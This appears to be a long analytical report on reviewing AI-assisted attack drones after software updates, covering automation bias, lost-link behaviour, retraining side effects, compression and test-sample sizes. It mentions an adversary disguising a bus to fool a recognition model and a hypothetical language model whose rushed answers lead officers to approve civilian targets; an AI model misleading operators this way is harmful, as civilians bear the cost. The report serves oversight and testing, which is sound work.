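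The time limit made the errors from these reversals larger, because the experts relied more on the AI, but it did not make the reversals more frequent. The researchers scored how far each expert moved from the unaided estimate towards the AI's, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. An expert who went from 20% to 30% when the AI proposed 40% would score 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it.

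Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, ran an experiment closer to the drone's case. In virtual reality, 17 people watched the ground from a simulated drone and had about two and a half seconds to decide whether each object was a target. A coloured marker showed how the AI had classified the object. When the AI was right, people were right in 87% to 90% of cases. When a fast AI gave an immediate but wrong cue, their accuracy fell to 50.2%, close to chance. When a slower AI gave a wrong cue, after people had begun to judge for themselves, their accuracy was 61.1%. The fast AI was also less accurate overall, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speed from that of accuracy.

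Baker and colleagues also simulated groups by combining the participants' answers. Groups of eight reached only 74% accuracy under wrong cues from the fast AI, but 100% under wrong cues from the slow one. People misled immediately by a cue tend to make the same mistake, so adding a second operator to check each proposal may protect civilians less than it seems. Neither experiment tested a fall from four minutes to 80 seconds. Reviewers would need a trial at the pace the new software produces, including busy periods.

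### Less information on the screen

Some losses of information are obvious, such as an update that replaces video with still pictures to save bandwidth. A change in the confidence setting, which determines how sure the program must be before it proposes a target, is harder to notice. Suppose the drones search an area with 10 real targets and 1,000 other objects, and two operators have an hour to deal with the proposals.

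| | Lower setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets proposed | 9 | 7 |
| Real targets missed | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms | 50 | 10 |
| Share of proposals that are right | 15% | 41% |
| Time for each proposal | about 2 minutes | about 7 minutes |

The stricter setting may not be safer for civilians if it makes the operators less alert. If they catch 90% of false alarms under both settings, they wrongly approve five objects under the lower setting and one under the stricter one. But if they came to trust the stricter setting and caught only half of its false alarms, they would wrongly approve five objects under that setting too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people accept wrong advice more often from automation that is constantly accurate than from automation whose accuracy varies. It isn't possible to tell from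 the program's own figures whether the operators would become less alert.

The stricter setting also hides two more real targets from the operators. One of them might be a launcher about to fire at a town. If the program also warns of civilians near a target, a stricter setting for those warnings could make the drone more dangerous because fewer warnings would appear.

The way a system displays advice affects how people use it, even when the advice stays the same. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) compared an augmented-reality "X-ray" view with a small flat map. In each block of eight trials, the AI recommended something other than the best target three times. Participants over-relied on it in an average of 1.41 trials with the X-ray view and 0.72 with the map. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people how confident the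 AI was helped them follow right suggestions and resist wrong ones. An update that shortened the drone's label from "military, 91%" to "military" could therefore weaken the operator's judgement, even though a developer might consider the change cosmetic.

### A changed default

Moving the drone from the proposal configuration to the veto configuration makes a heavy workload more dangerous. Suppose a call from headquarters distracts a busy operator for four minutes. At 80 seconds per proposal, three proposals go unanswered, and in the veto configuration the drone attacks all three targets because no one vetoed them.

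The operator's reluctance to kill also protects people less under a veto than under an approval requirement. People blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same, according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues. If an attack needs approval, a wrong one happens only when the operator presses the button, but under a veto it goes ahead if the operator hesitates, as an operator who is unsure about the lorry is likely to do.

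Even the wording of a request may affect how closely people examine it. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 experiment, compared a software agent that reported what it thought an object was with one that reported having marked it as friendly, enemy or not a target. People were more distrustful of the agent that offered an opinion, and the paper suggests that they may have accepted the other agent's marks at face value. This is only indirect evidence about vetoes, but it suggests that reviewers should test the exact messages operators will see, because "possible military lorry" and "lorry marked for attack" may not get the same scrutiny.

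### What the drone does when the link fails

A software update can change what a drone does when it loses its connection to the operator, who has no reason to notice the change while the connection works. The old software might have sent the drone home, while the new software lets it pursue the last approved target for another five minutes. The operator approved that attack based on what was visible at the time. If a bus then arrives near the target, the operator can't withdraw the approval because the connection is lost.

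A change to the radio can have a similar effect even if the drone's instructions stay the same. Suppose the signal drops out ten times during a flight, for five seconds each time. A drone that waits ten seconds before treating the link as lost never starts its emergency routine. If a new radio reports a loss after three seconds, the drone starts the routine ten times. Reviewers therefore need to know both what the routine does and how often it will run.

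A lost-link routine can also depend on people. In August 2021, a control-station workstation locked up during a flight of an RQ-4B, a large American surveillance drone, near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the aircraft had to return on a preprogrammed route. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*, it failed to descend as planned because the pilot had not cut the ground communications interface in time, and it crashed into a field. Although the drone was not attacking anything, the accident is a good reason to include the ground crew in lost-link trials, because a test of the flight software alone could miss a step that somebody has to take at the console.

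### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defence system, shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three airmen. According to the inquiries, the crews had the authority to hold fire but little time or information for deciding whether to do so. The inquiries did not attribute the shootdowns to a software update.

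One of the aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply because its equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

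The British board of inquiry found several contributory factors. The computer's criteria for recognising these missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider view of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

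US Central Command also investigated and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). An operator can therefore follow procedures and still fail to provide the check that reviewers expect.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the whole campaign and found its operating protocol "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack. But Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for every missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare misidentification was likely to happen eventually.

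The board also judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles, with eight confirmed interceptions and one probable. It still recommended more operator oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. Somebody would then have to test whether operators used the added control well.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output. Direct evidence about soldiers is scarce, but Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger, from nine countries and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

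Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets in 3.9%. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets.

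The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the system was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that their adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two conditions. This is encouraging about military training, but it creates a problem after an update. If operators still believe that the drone's program is thoroughly tested when only the previous version was, they will trust it more than they should.

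The cadets' low rates may not apply to drone operators. The cadets were answering a survey rather than fighting, and they made up their own minds before seeing the advice, whereas an operator in the proposal configuration usually sees the computer's box first. The experiment also did not measure how often people missed something the AI left out.

Earlier experiments produced larger effects. In the two simulations in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), participants identified enemies and civilian allies and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell by about 20%. They were less willing to change their minds about a civilian than about an enemy, which suggests that bad advice may lead people to call off an attack more easily than to launch one. That caution is useful when an operator has to approve attacks, but it offers less protection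 when the weapon attacks unless the operator vetoes it.

### When more human input makes things worse

Automation can also help armed forces comply with the law. In the pathology experiment, the AI improved the experts' accuracy overall despite the reversals it caused. A drone's computer could likewise detect a person behind a wall whom a tired operator had missed, or cancel an attack as soon as a bus appeared. Requiring an operator to confirm the cancellation would add human input, but the delay might kill the passengers.

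People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. In their experiment, both cadets and civilians failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This rate is a rough measure of distrust, since some participants may have been confident in their first answer.

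More time alone does not solve this problem. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. An operator who gets the four minutes back might spare more civilian lorries but also let more ammunition lorries through.

The case for less human input is strongest when trials closely match the conditions of use and the computer has all the relevant facts. It is weaker when the operator knows something that is missing from the computer's data, such as a village market that morning. Reviewers could compare the errors of the operator alone, the computer alone and the two together. If the two together do worse than the computer alone, the armed force should redesign the operator's role before counting it as a safeguard.

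### Two standards of human control

Governments and campaigners disagree about what a person must contribute to an attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, called on states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The Department of Defense instead requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The British position combines elements of both. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, one Ministry of Defence document calls for "appropriate human oversight", while in its wider framework the ministry seeks meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Neither standard sets a time in seconds or an acceptable error rate.

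Control usually implies that a person can still affect what the weapon does, whereas a commander who sets limits before launch may be exercising judgement. The table shows what a re-review could measure under each standard. These measures are inferences, since neither standard prescribes a test.

| Change | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Less time | Share of wrong proposals that operators catch at the new pace | Whether commanders know the pace at which operators become unreliable and can limit it |
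| Less information | Whether operators can find what the computer left out | Whether commanders have error rates for the new setting |
| Changed default | Share of wrong attacks that operators cancel in time | Whether a commander can decide when silence may count as consent |
| Different behaviour without a link | Longest period in which nobody can stop an attack | Whether the drone keeps to the limits set before launch |

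The two standards overlap in practice, since reviewers need to know under either one how often operators reject civilian vehicles as targets. The American standard more readily allows a weapon whose operator can't intervene, as long as commanders understood it well enough when they launched it.

The Senate's draft defence bill would bring the American standard closer to the other standard. According to Liang, it would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The current directive requires that a design allow people to exercise judgement, which an engineer can largely check from the controls and displays. Checking whether people actually exercise it requires watching them work.

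Counting approvals would not show whether operators rely on the system appropriately. Under the definition used in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. With the stricter confidence setting, 7 of the 17 proposals were right. An operator who approved exactly those seven would make no mistakes. One who approved seven at random would have the same approval rate but would, on average, approve about three real targets and four false alarms.

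Reviewers can tell such operators apart by mixing enough proposals known to be wrong into a realistic exercise. If an operator approves 5% of wrong proposals, a trial with 20 of them has a 36% chance of revealing no mistakes (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 60, the chance falls to about 5%.

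## Why a retrained model needs fresh evidence

A trial with 60 wrong proposals measures how well operators catch the mistakes of one version of the drone's recognition program. The supplier will eventually retrain that program on new or additional data, producing a new version. Without retraining, the program may miss enemy lorries that have been repainted since it was trained. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), performance can fall if developers don't retrain quickly when the operating environment changes. But retraining can also unintentionally change how the program labels other vehicles, so the trial's results may not hold for the new version.

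### From camera picture to label

A digital picture is a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. The recognition program multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds the results and repeats this through many layers. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, such as "military lorry", "civilian lorry" or "ambulance", and the program picks the label with the highest score.

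Developers collect pictures with known labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps until the program labels most of those pictures correctly. The finished set of weights is the trained model.

A toy model that looks at only two features of a lorry shows how new training data can have side effects. Its formula is

score = *w* × cover + dullness − 1.5

Cover is 1 if the lorry has a canvas cover, and dullness runs from 0 for bright paint to 1 for matt green. A score above zero means "military". The weight *w* starts at 1.0. The developers then add pictures of brightly painted army lorries, and training raises *w* to 1.4.

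| Lorry | Cover | Dullness | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt green army lorry | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Bright army lorry | 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Dusty vegetable lorry | 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The new model recognises the bright army lorry, as the developers wanted, but it also labels the vegetable lorry as military. That label changed because the same weight contributes to every lorry's score. Nobody wrote a rule about vegetable lorries, and the new pictures may not have included one. A real model has millions of weights and could tell these two lorries apart by other features. But many of its weights affect several labels, so a developer can't tell from the new weights which pictures the model will label differently.

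When an engineer corrects the drone's maintenance log, the correction changes a few lines of code, and the engineer can search for every other part of the software that uses them. If only the log uses those lines, there is a good reason to keep relying on the old camera tests. Retraining offers no such way to trace what a change affects. A supplier could even call the retrained program "the same software", since every line of code may be identical and only the weights different.

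Edits to conventional code still need checking, partly because the code around a trained model can distort its results. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) examines such code, which selects video frames and converts scores for testing. A fault there can produce a wrong result that looks normal, without causing a crash. When the researchers corrected one such fault, accuracy rose only from 48.3% to 48.5%, so a check of overall accuracy would have passed both versions.

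### Chance in training

Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the pictures in random order. Two training runs can therefore produce different models from the same data.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of a large image-recognition network that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, but their results differed on 10.4% of those photographs. If half of the differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would turn 5.2% of all results from right to wrong without changing overall accuracy.

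In the same research, averaging the outputs of several networks made the results more stable, but the averaged version had about sixteen times as many weights, which is a lot for a small drone's onboard computer. Newer work suggests that averaging doesn't always help. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) measured how often predictions changed between training runs. Combining models always reduced these changes when the models were trained on different random samples of the data, but not always when they differed only in their random starting weights.

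These results are a strong reason to test a new version even if the supplier argues that the data and training method are the same as before. Developers can make a training run repeatable by fixing all the random choices, but that stops helping once they add new pictures, which is normally why they retrain.

### Equal scores, different behaviour in the field

Models that score the same on a standard test can perform differently under conditions the test doesn't cover. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports an experiment with 50 copies of one network, trained identically except for the random choices involved. On ordinary photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

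Choosing the copy with the best score on ordinary photographs would not have solved the problem, because those scores were only weakly related to scores on the distorted photographs, and the relationship could have been due to chance.

The same paper reports a medical case that is closer to a drone with a replacement camera. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease differed only in the random start of their final training. The researchers tested them on pictures from the camera types used in training and from one new type. The copies' performance varied more on the new type than on the familiar ones. Two copies had almost identical confidence levels on the familiar types but clearly different ones on the new type.

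The drone's retrained program could match the old one on clear daytime video but do much worse in smoke. If the original trials included smoke, the new trials should too, even if the supplier retrained the program only to recognise a new kind of tank.

### Abilities that disappear

Training a model on a narrow task can damage what it learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, studied this effect in object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. They took detectors trained on a wide range of objects, trained them further on a narrow set, and tested them on 21,861 objects from categories covered in the original training but not in the narrow set.

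One detector, OWLv2, drew boxes around 97.96% of these objects before the extra training and 78.00% afterwards. Its average precision on them, a score out of 100 that depends on both finding and naming objects, fell from 55.64 to 7.17, while its accuracy on the new task improved. A test containing only objects from the new task could not have revealed this loss, regardless of how many pictures it used.

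Suppose the drone's developers retrain its program on pictures of a new tank, and afterwards the program still draws boxes around ambulances but no longer names them correctly. The danger depends on how the program handles objects it can't identify. If it passes an ambulance to an operator as "unknown", the operator may recognise the red cross. If it has to choose from a list of military vehicles, the ambulance could become a target.

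A detector can be retrained without forgetting much. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025), one learned to recognise fruit with very little loss on its original categories, although the developers had taken no special precautions. Forgetting can also be uneven. *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector* (2025) found a lot of forgetting in the part of a detector that names objects but little in the part that proposes where they are. Bui and colleagues also found that naming got worse first.

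Blending a quarter of the original model back into the retrained one restored some of the lost coverage in every case that Bui and colleagues tried, while lowering accuracy on the new task by at most 2.47 points. The blended model is a new version, so reviewers would need results for it too. They should also keep test pictures of ambulances, buses and other protected objects and use them after every retraining, even when the update concerns only tanks.

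### Right before, wrong now

Suppose an update raises the program's accuracy from 95% to 96%. In a test of 10,000 pictures, the updated program might correct 400 of the old version's errors (4% of all pictures) but make 300 new ones (3%) on pictures the old version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,200 | 300 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 400 | 100 | 500 |
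| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new version makes 400 mistakes, 100 fewer than the old version, but 300 of them are new. Operators who have learned over several months that the program confuses fuel tankers with milk tankers may be watching for the wrong errors.

The 300 new mistakes may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose 400 of the pictures show ambulances, and the old version labelled 380 of them correctly. If 200 of the new mistakes are on ambulances and none of the improvements are, accuracy on ambulances drops from 95% to 45%, even though overall accuracy rises to 96%.

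Researchers call a change from right to wrong a "negative flip", and real updates produce many of them. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) replaced a network trained on half of ImageNet's categories with a larger network trained on all of them. On the old categories, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the pictures went from right to wrong, which means about 9.4% went from wrong to right. A special training method reduced the negative flips to about 3.5% and lowered the error rate further.

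Developers can't easily predict which cases will flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined real updates of language models, including five in which average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. They looked for warning signs, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two versions' outputs, but no sign worked best for all tasks and updates. On code-writing tasks, the old version's confidence was often a poor guide to which answers would go wrong. These models answer questions and write code rather than recognise vehicles, so this is only indirect evidence about drones, but it suggests that developers can't be sure of finding the affected cases without running tests.

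Developers can sometimes protect the category that matters most. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, updated a Fujitsu model that classifies pictures of cars for security. They adapted a repair technique and prevented new mistakes in one chosen category. Reviewers could ask for the same protection for ambulances, but they would still need to see the results for ambulances and every other category.

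### Shrinking a model to fit the drone

Developers often train a model on powerful computers and then compress it for the small processor on a drone. One method, quantisation, stores each weight less precisely. A 32-bit number can take billions of values, while an 8-bit number can take only 256. Rounding the weights changes the model's scores slightly, which can be enough to reverse a close decision.

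Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, tested this with four image models, four widely used conversion tools and 7,854 pictures. In one of the closest comparisons, 8-bit conversion lowered a model's accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points but changed 4.07% of its decisions. The conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, so accuracy barely changed. In about 100 further cases, the model exchanged one wrong label for another. The four conversions that kept accuracy within one percentage point changed between 2.42% and 4.07% of decisions.

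On two networks designed for mobile devices, 8-bit conversion cut accuracy by 2.57 to 84.25 points, depending on the network and the tool. Conversions that kept the full 32-bit precision changed no decisions.

Pruning, which removes parts of a network, also affects small models more. In *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI* (2026), it lowered accuracy by 1.86 points in a large network and 8.98 points in a compact one. Drones need compact networks, so the models that most need to fit on limited hardware may also lose the most accuracy when pruned.

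Compression can work well on drones. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) reports that an 8-bit model on a tiny drone kept the 90% accuracy of an earlier 16-bit one. But Rane would also have seen an unchanged total if the corrected and introduced errors had cancelled exactly. Reviewers should therefore ask for results from the compressed version on the drone's own processor, and for a count of the decisions that changed.

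### How many trials are enough

To be 95% confident that the new version wrongly marks fewer than 0.1% of civilian vehicles as military, reviewers need it to pass about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 2,995. At this confidence level, dividing 3 by the failure rate gives roughly the number of trials needed.

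| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The same arithmetic applies to Rane's full-precision conversions. They changed no decisions on 7,854 pictures, which gives 95% confidence that the true rate of changes is below about 0.04%.

A single failure raises the requirement from about 3,000 trials to about 4,700. Programs that meet the limit will often fail the test. A program with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. To pass reliably, a supplier has to build a program with a failure rate well below the limit or pay for many more trials.

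The trials also have to be independent and representative. A camera that records 25 pictures a second produces 3,000 in two minutes, but 3,000 pictures of the same bus on the same street are closer to one trial than to 3,000. A perfect result in open desert doesn't show how the model will perform in a town. If reviewers want the same confidence for each of four conditions (town by day, town by night, open country by day and open country by night), they need about 12,000 trials. With a new version every month, they need about 144,000 a year.

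Running 12,000 tests with live missiles would be impossible, but most tests of a recognition program need only pictures with known contents, and a computer can process that many quickly. It is harder to collect enough different pictures, label them correctly and keep them away from the developers. If the developers see the test pictures and adjust the program until it passes, the result no longer shows how the program will perform on new pictures.

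A limit of 0.1% may also be too high. If the drone's computer examines 100,000 civilian vehicles during a campaign, it could mark up to about 100 of them as military at that rate. How much that matters depends on whether an operator checks them before an attack, so the acceptable rate and the number of trials needed depend on the configuration.

### How much old evidence carries over

Reviewers don't have to start again from nothing, because much of the evidence doesn't depend on the program's weights.

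| Evidence from the old version | Can reviewers use it for the retrained version? |
|---|---|
| Medical and blast studies of the missile | Yes, if the missile and the types of target are the same |
| Test pictures with known labels | Yes, but testers have to run them through the new version |
| Error rates of the recognition program | No, unless a comparison shows that the two versions behave almost identically |
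| Share of wrong proposals that operators catch | Only if the new mistakes are as easy to notice as the old ones |
| Tests of other software that uses the program's output | Only if that software still works with the new output |

The last row is easy to overlook. In a self-driving system, for example, a recognition model passes information to other models that plan the route. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) examines how to keep such a system working after an update to the recognition model, either by retraining the later models or by adding a small adapter between them and the updated model. An update could cause the same problem in a drone if its steering software depends on the recognition program to track a moving lorry.

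The old version's error rate can still be used if the retrained version almost always gives the same labels. The new version's error rate can't be higher than the old one's plus the share of cases in which their labels differ. Suppose the old version passed 3,000 trials without a failure, so its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Testers then run both versions on 30,000 more pictures from the same conditions and find no differences, so the versions disagree in less than 0.01% of cases, also with 95% confidence. The new version's failure rate is then below 0.11% with at least 90% confidence, because each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being wrong.

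This comparison takes little work because the testers don't need to know what the 30,000 pictures show, only whether the two versions give the same label. It works well for a careful conversion to a different file format but is much less useful for a typical retraining. If the versions disagree in 7% of cases, as they do in the example with 95% and 96% accuracy, the method can guarantee only that the new failure rate is below 7.1%.

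Rane offers a quicker way to detect a change, using the 200 pictures for which the original model's top two labels were closest in score. Every converted image model that changed at least 0.5% of its decisions on the full set also changed at least one on these 200 pictures. The same check with 200 randomly chosen pictures missed some of those models.

Reviewers should use such a check only as a warning. A changed label is good evidence that the old error rates no longer apply, but finding no changes doesn't prove that they still do. Rane tested converted models, not retrained ones. When conversion badly damaged a model, many of the changed labels were outside the close cases. Retraining could likewise change labels that the old version had assigned with high confidence.

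The safest approach is to presume that the old error rates don't apply after retraining, and to let the supplier rebut this by comparing the old and new versions. When the change is trivial, the presumption adds little work, because the two versions will agree. It also makes the supplier, who knows what changed and wants to field the new version, responsible for collecting more evidence.

### What explanations can and cannot tell reviewers

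Developers have tools meant to explain why a model gave a certain label. Some produce a heat map highlighting the parts of a picture that most influenced the label. Others score each feature by how much it contributed.

Such an explanation can help reviewers find a bad shortcut. Suppose the program labels a lorry as military, and the heat map highlights the muddy track under it instead of the lorry. Perhaps most army lorries in the training pictures were on muddy tracks. Testers could check this by showing the program farm lorries on mud and army lorries on tarmac. If the labels followed the road surface, reviewers would have found a serious fault that an average error rate might have hidden.

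A heat map that highlights sensible features is weaker evidence. It may show that the wheels and the cargo bed influenced the label, but not that the program can distinguish a military cargo bed from a civilian one. It also covers only one picture, so it can't show how often the program will mislabel others.

The explanations can be unstable. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examined SHAP, a popular method for dividing the credit among features, on data such as credit and medical records. SHAP's explanations changed when the researchers retrained the model with different random choices, and also when the model stayed the same and only the explanation tool's random choices differed. A reviewer who receives a single explanation therefore can't know whether a second run would give the same one.

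Reviewers also cannot assume that an explanation of the old version applies to the new one. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), researchers used four explanation methods to compare models that differed only because of randomness in their training. Models with similar performance could still rely on different features. The old program might have recognised army lorries by their wheels, while the retrained one might recognise them by their colour and fail if the enemy repaints them.

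Reviewers can reasonably ask for explanations of the mistakes found in trials and of a sample of correct labels, with several runs for each. They should use the results to choose further tests and should not accept a convincing heat map in place of an error rate.

### Is tested behaviour enough?

Someone might object that a program's inner workings shouldn't matter to a lawyer. Article 36 concerns whether the use of a weapon would break the law, and a missile that hits a bus does the same harm whatever happened inside its computer. Armed forces don't examine a soldier's brain before issuing a rifle. A program that has correctly distinguished military from civilian vehicles in thousands of realistic trials may protect civilians better than a simpler program that everyone understands but that makes more mistakes.

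This objection is right about the law. Article 36 doesn't require a weapon's software to be explainable, and a rule that banned every opaque model could lead to more civilian deaths if the alternative were less accurate. The objection also fits the evidence that explanations are less dependable than a well-designed trial.

Buchan argues more cautiously that, without a sound technical explanation, a good record in tests may be "more luck than judgement". Luck is an unlikely explanation for 3,000 independent successes if the weapon will be used in the conditions that the trials sampled. His concern is much stronger for conditions that the trials didn't sample. The 50 networks with almost equal scores on ordinary photographs performed differently on pixelated ones, and nobody could have discovered this by repeating the ordinary test.

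The enemy also has some control over the conditions. Buchan describes an attacker who alters the appearance of a school bus so that an AI system mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. Random pictures of buses are unlikely to include that disguise, so a low error rate on them is weak evidence of how the program will respond to a deliberate trick. Knowing which features the program relies on could help testers invent such tricks before an enemy does.

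A legal review can therefore rest on tested behaviour if the approval doesn't extend far beyond the tested conditions. If the retrained program has passed trials only in daylight and open country, the reviewers can limit its use to those conditions until somebody has tested it elsewhere. Buchan suggests similar restrictions when experts can't show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. Reviewers could allow only defensive use, confine the system to stable and predictable environments, or require direct human control throughout. If no restriction would be adequate, they may have to conclude that using the weapon would be unlawful. These limits are harder to maintain for a system that keeps learning during operations, because its behaviour can change after testing without anyone installing an update.

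## Weapons that keep learning after deployment

In situ learning is the process by which a deployed system changes its own behaviour during operations, without an update from a developer. Computer scientists usually call it online learning, as opposed to offline learning, which ends before the system enters service. If the drone's recognition program could learn in situ, it would use the data from each flight to adjust its own weights.

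The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, sensors stop recognising them as military, and the software is updated in response. An update has a developer and a release date, so a lawyer can ask for test results before anyone installs it. If a drone learned after a few flights that tanks can have tyres on them, there would be no release to examine. A second drone that never saw such a tank would keep its old behaviour, so two drones with the same software version could select different targets.

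A fielded system's behaviour can change without the system learning anything. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines a language model that helps officers analyse targets. When officers under pressure type urgent requests, the model answers faster but less accurately, and as a result they approve civilian targets. The model hasn't changed since its review and would have responded to urgent requests the same way on its first day, but the discovery is still a good reason to re-examine the approval.

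### Does any fielded weapon learn this way?

Recent work discusses in situ learning but names no fielded weapon that does it. Kwik's examples are hypothetical. A paper from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA, 2026) lists five existing weapons with different degrees of autonomy, including Israel's Harpy, which attacks air defences with no human in the loop, and a South Korean sentry robot. The paper warns that machine-learning systems evolve unpredictably during deployment, but it doesn't describe any of the five as learning in service.

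A weapon can be autonomous without learning. The ICRC points out that air-defence systems, which can be autonomous, generally run on simple rules rather than AI. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told reporters in August 2026 that armed forces were already using autonomous weapons on the battlefield, but this is not evidence that those weapons learn. Armed forces seldom publish how their targeting software works, so a weapon that learns after deployment could be in service without the public knowing.

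Militaries have a clear reason to want a weapon that keeps learning after deployment. Kwik compares such a weapon to a spam filter, which keeps working because it adapts as spammers change their methods.

### Three difficulties for reviewers

McFarland and Assaad (2023), in *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons*, identify three difficulties in reviewing weapons that keep learning after deployment, one of which is predicting what the software will do. This is already hard for a weapon with fixed responses, because events in battle can combine in so many ways. With a learning weapon, the response to the twenty-first lorry may also depend on what happened when it attacked the first twenty. If each attack can end in one of three ways, 20 attacks have 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) possible histories, each of which could leave the program with slightly different weights.

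Reviewers must also decide how sure a weapon that selects targets has to be that a target is lawful. The law sets no single standard for this, even for people. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used "reasonable belief", while at least two states require "reasonable certainty" in their rules of engagement. Some commentators would accept a machine that does as well as a trained operator, and others would make the standard depend on how a failure affects compliance with each rule. Whichever standard reviewers choose, they need to know that the weapon will still meet it after it has changed itself.

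Reviewers may also be unable to get the information they need, because even a model's creators often can't explain its decisions. The Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* reports that many scientists and technology experts at a May 2025 symposium acknowledged that they did not yet fully understand how future autonomous weapons would reach lethal decisions. Good trial results can largely make up for this with a fixed model, but not with a learning weapon, because it may no longer behave as it did in the trials.

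### Optimising and modifying

McFarland and Assaad distinguish between learning that optimises a weapon's behaviour, making it better at pursuing a fixed goal, and learning that modifies the behaviour more extensively. In their example, a weapon that locates and shoots targets learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target, depending on the target's distance and speed. It still locates and shoots targets, but hits them more often.

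The correct lead, or distance to aim ahead of a moving target, is the target's speed multiplied by the time the round takes to arrive. For a lorry travelling at 20 metres a second and a round that takes 1.5 seconds, it is 30 metres. A weapon that learns the correct lead is fairly easy to review because only its aim changes, and engineers can limit how far. If the driver brakes, the round will land ahead of the lorry, perhaps at a bus stop, but reviewers can foresee that danger and measure it in trials.

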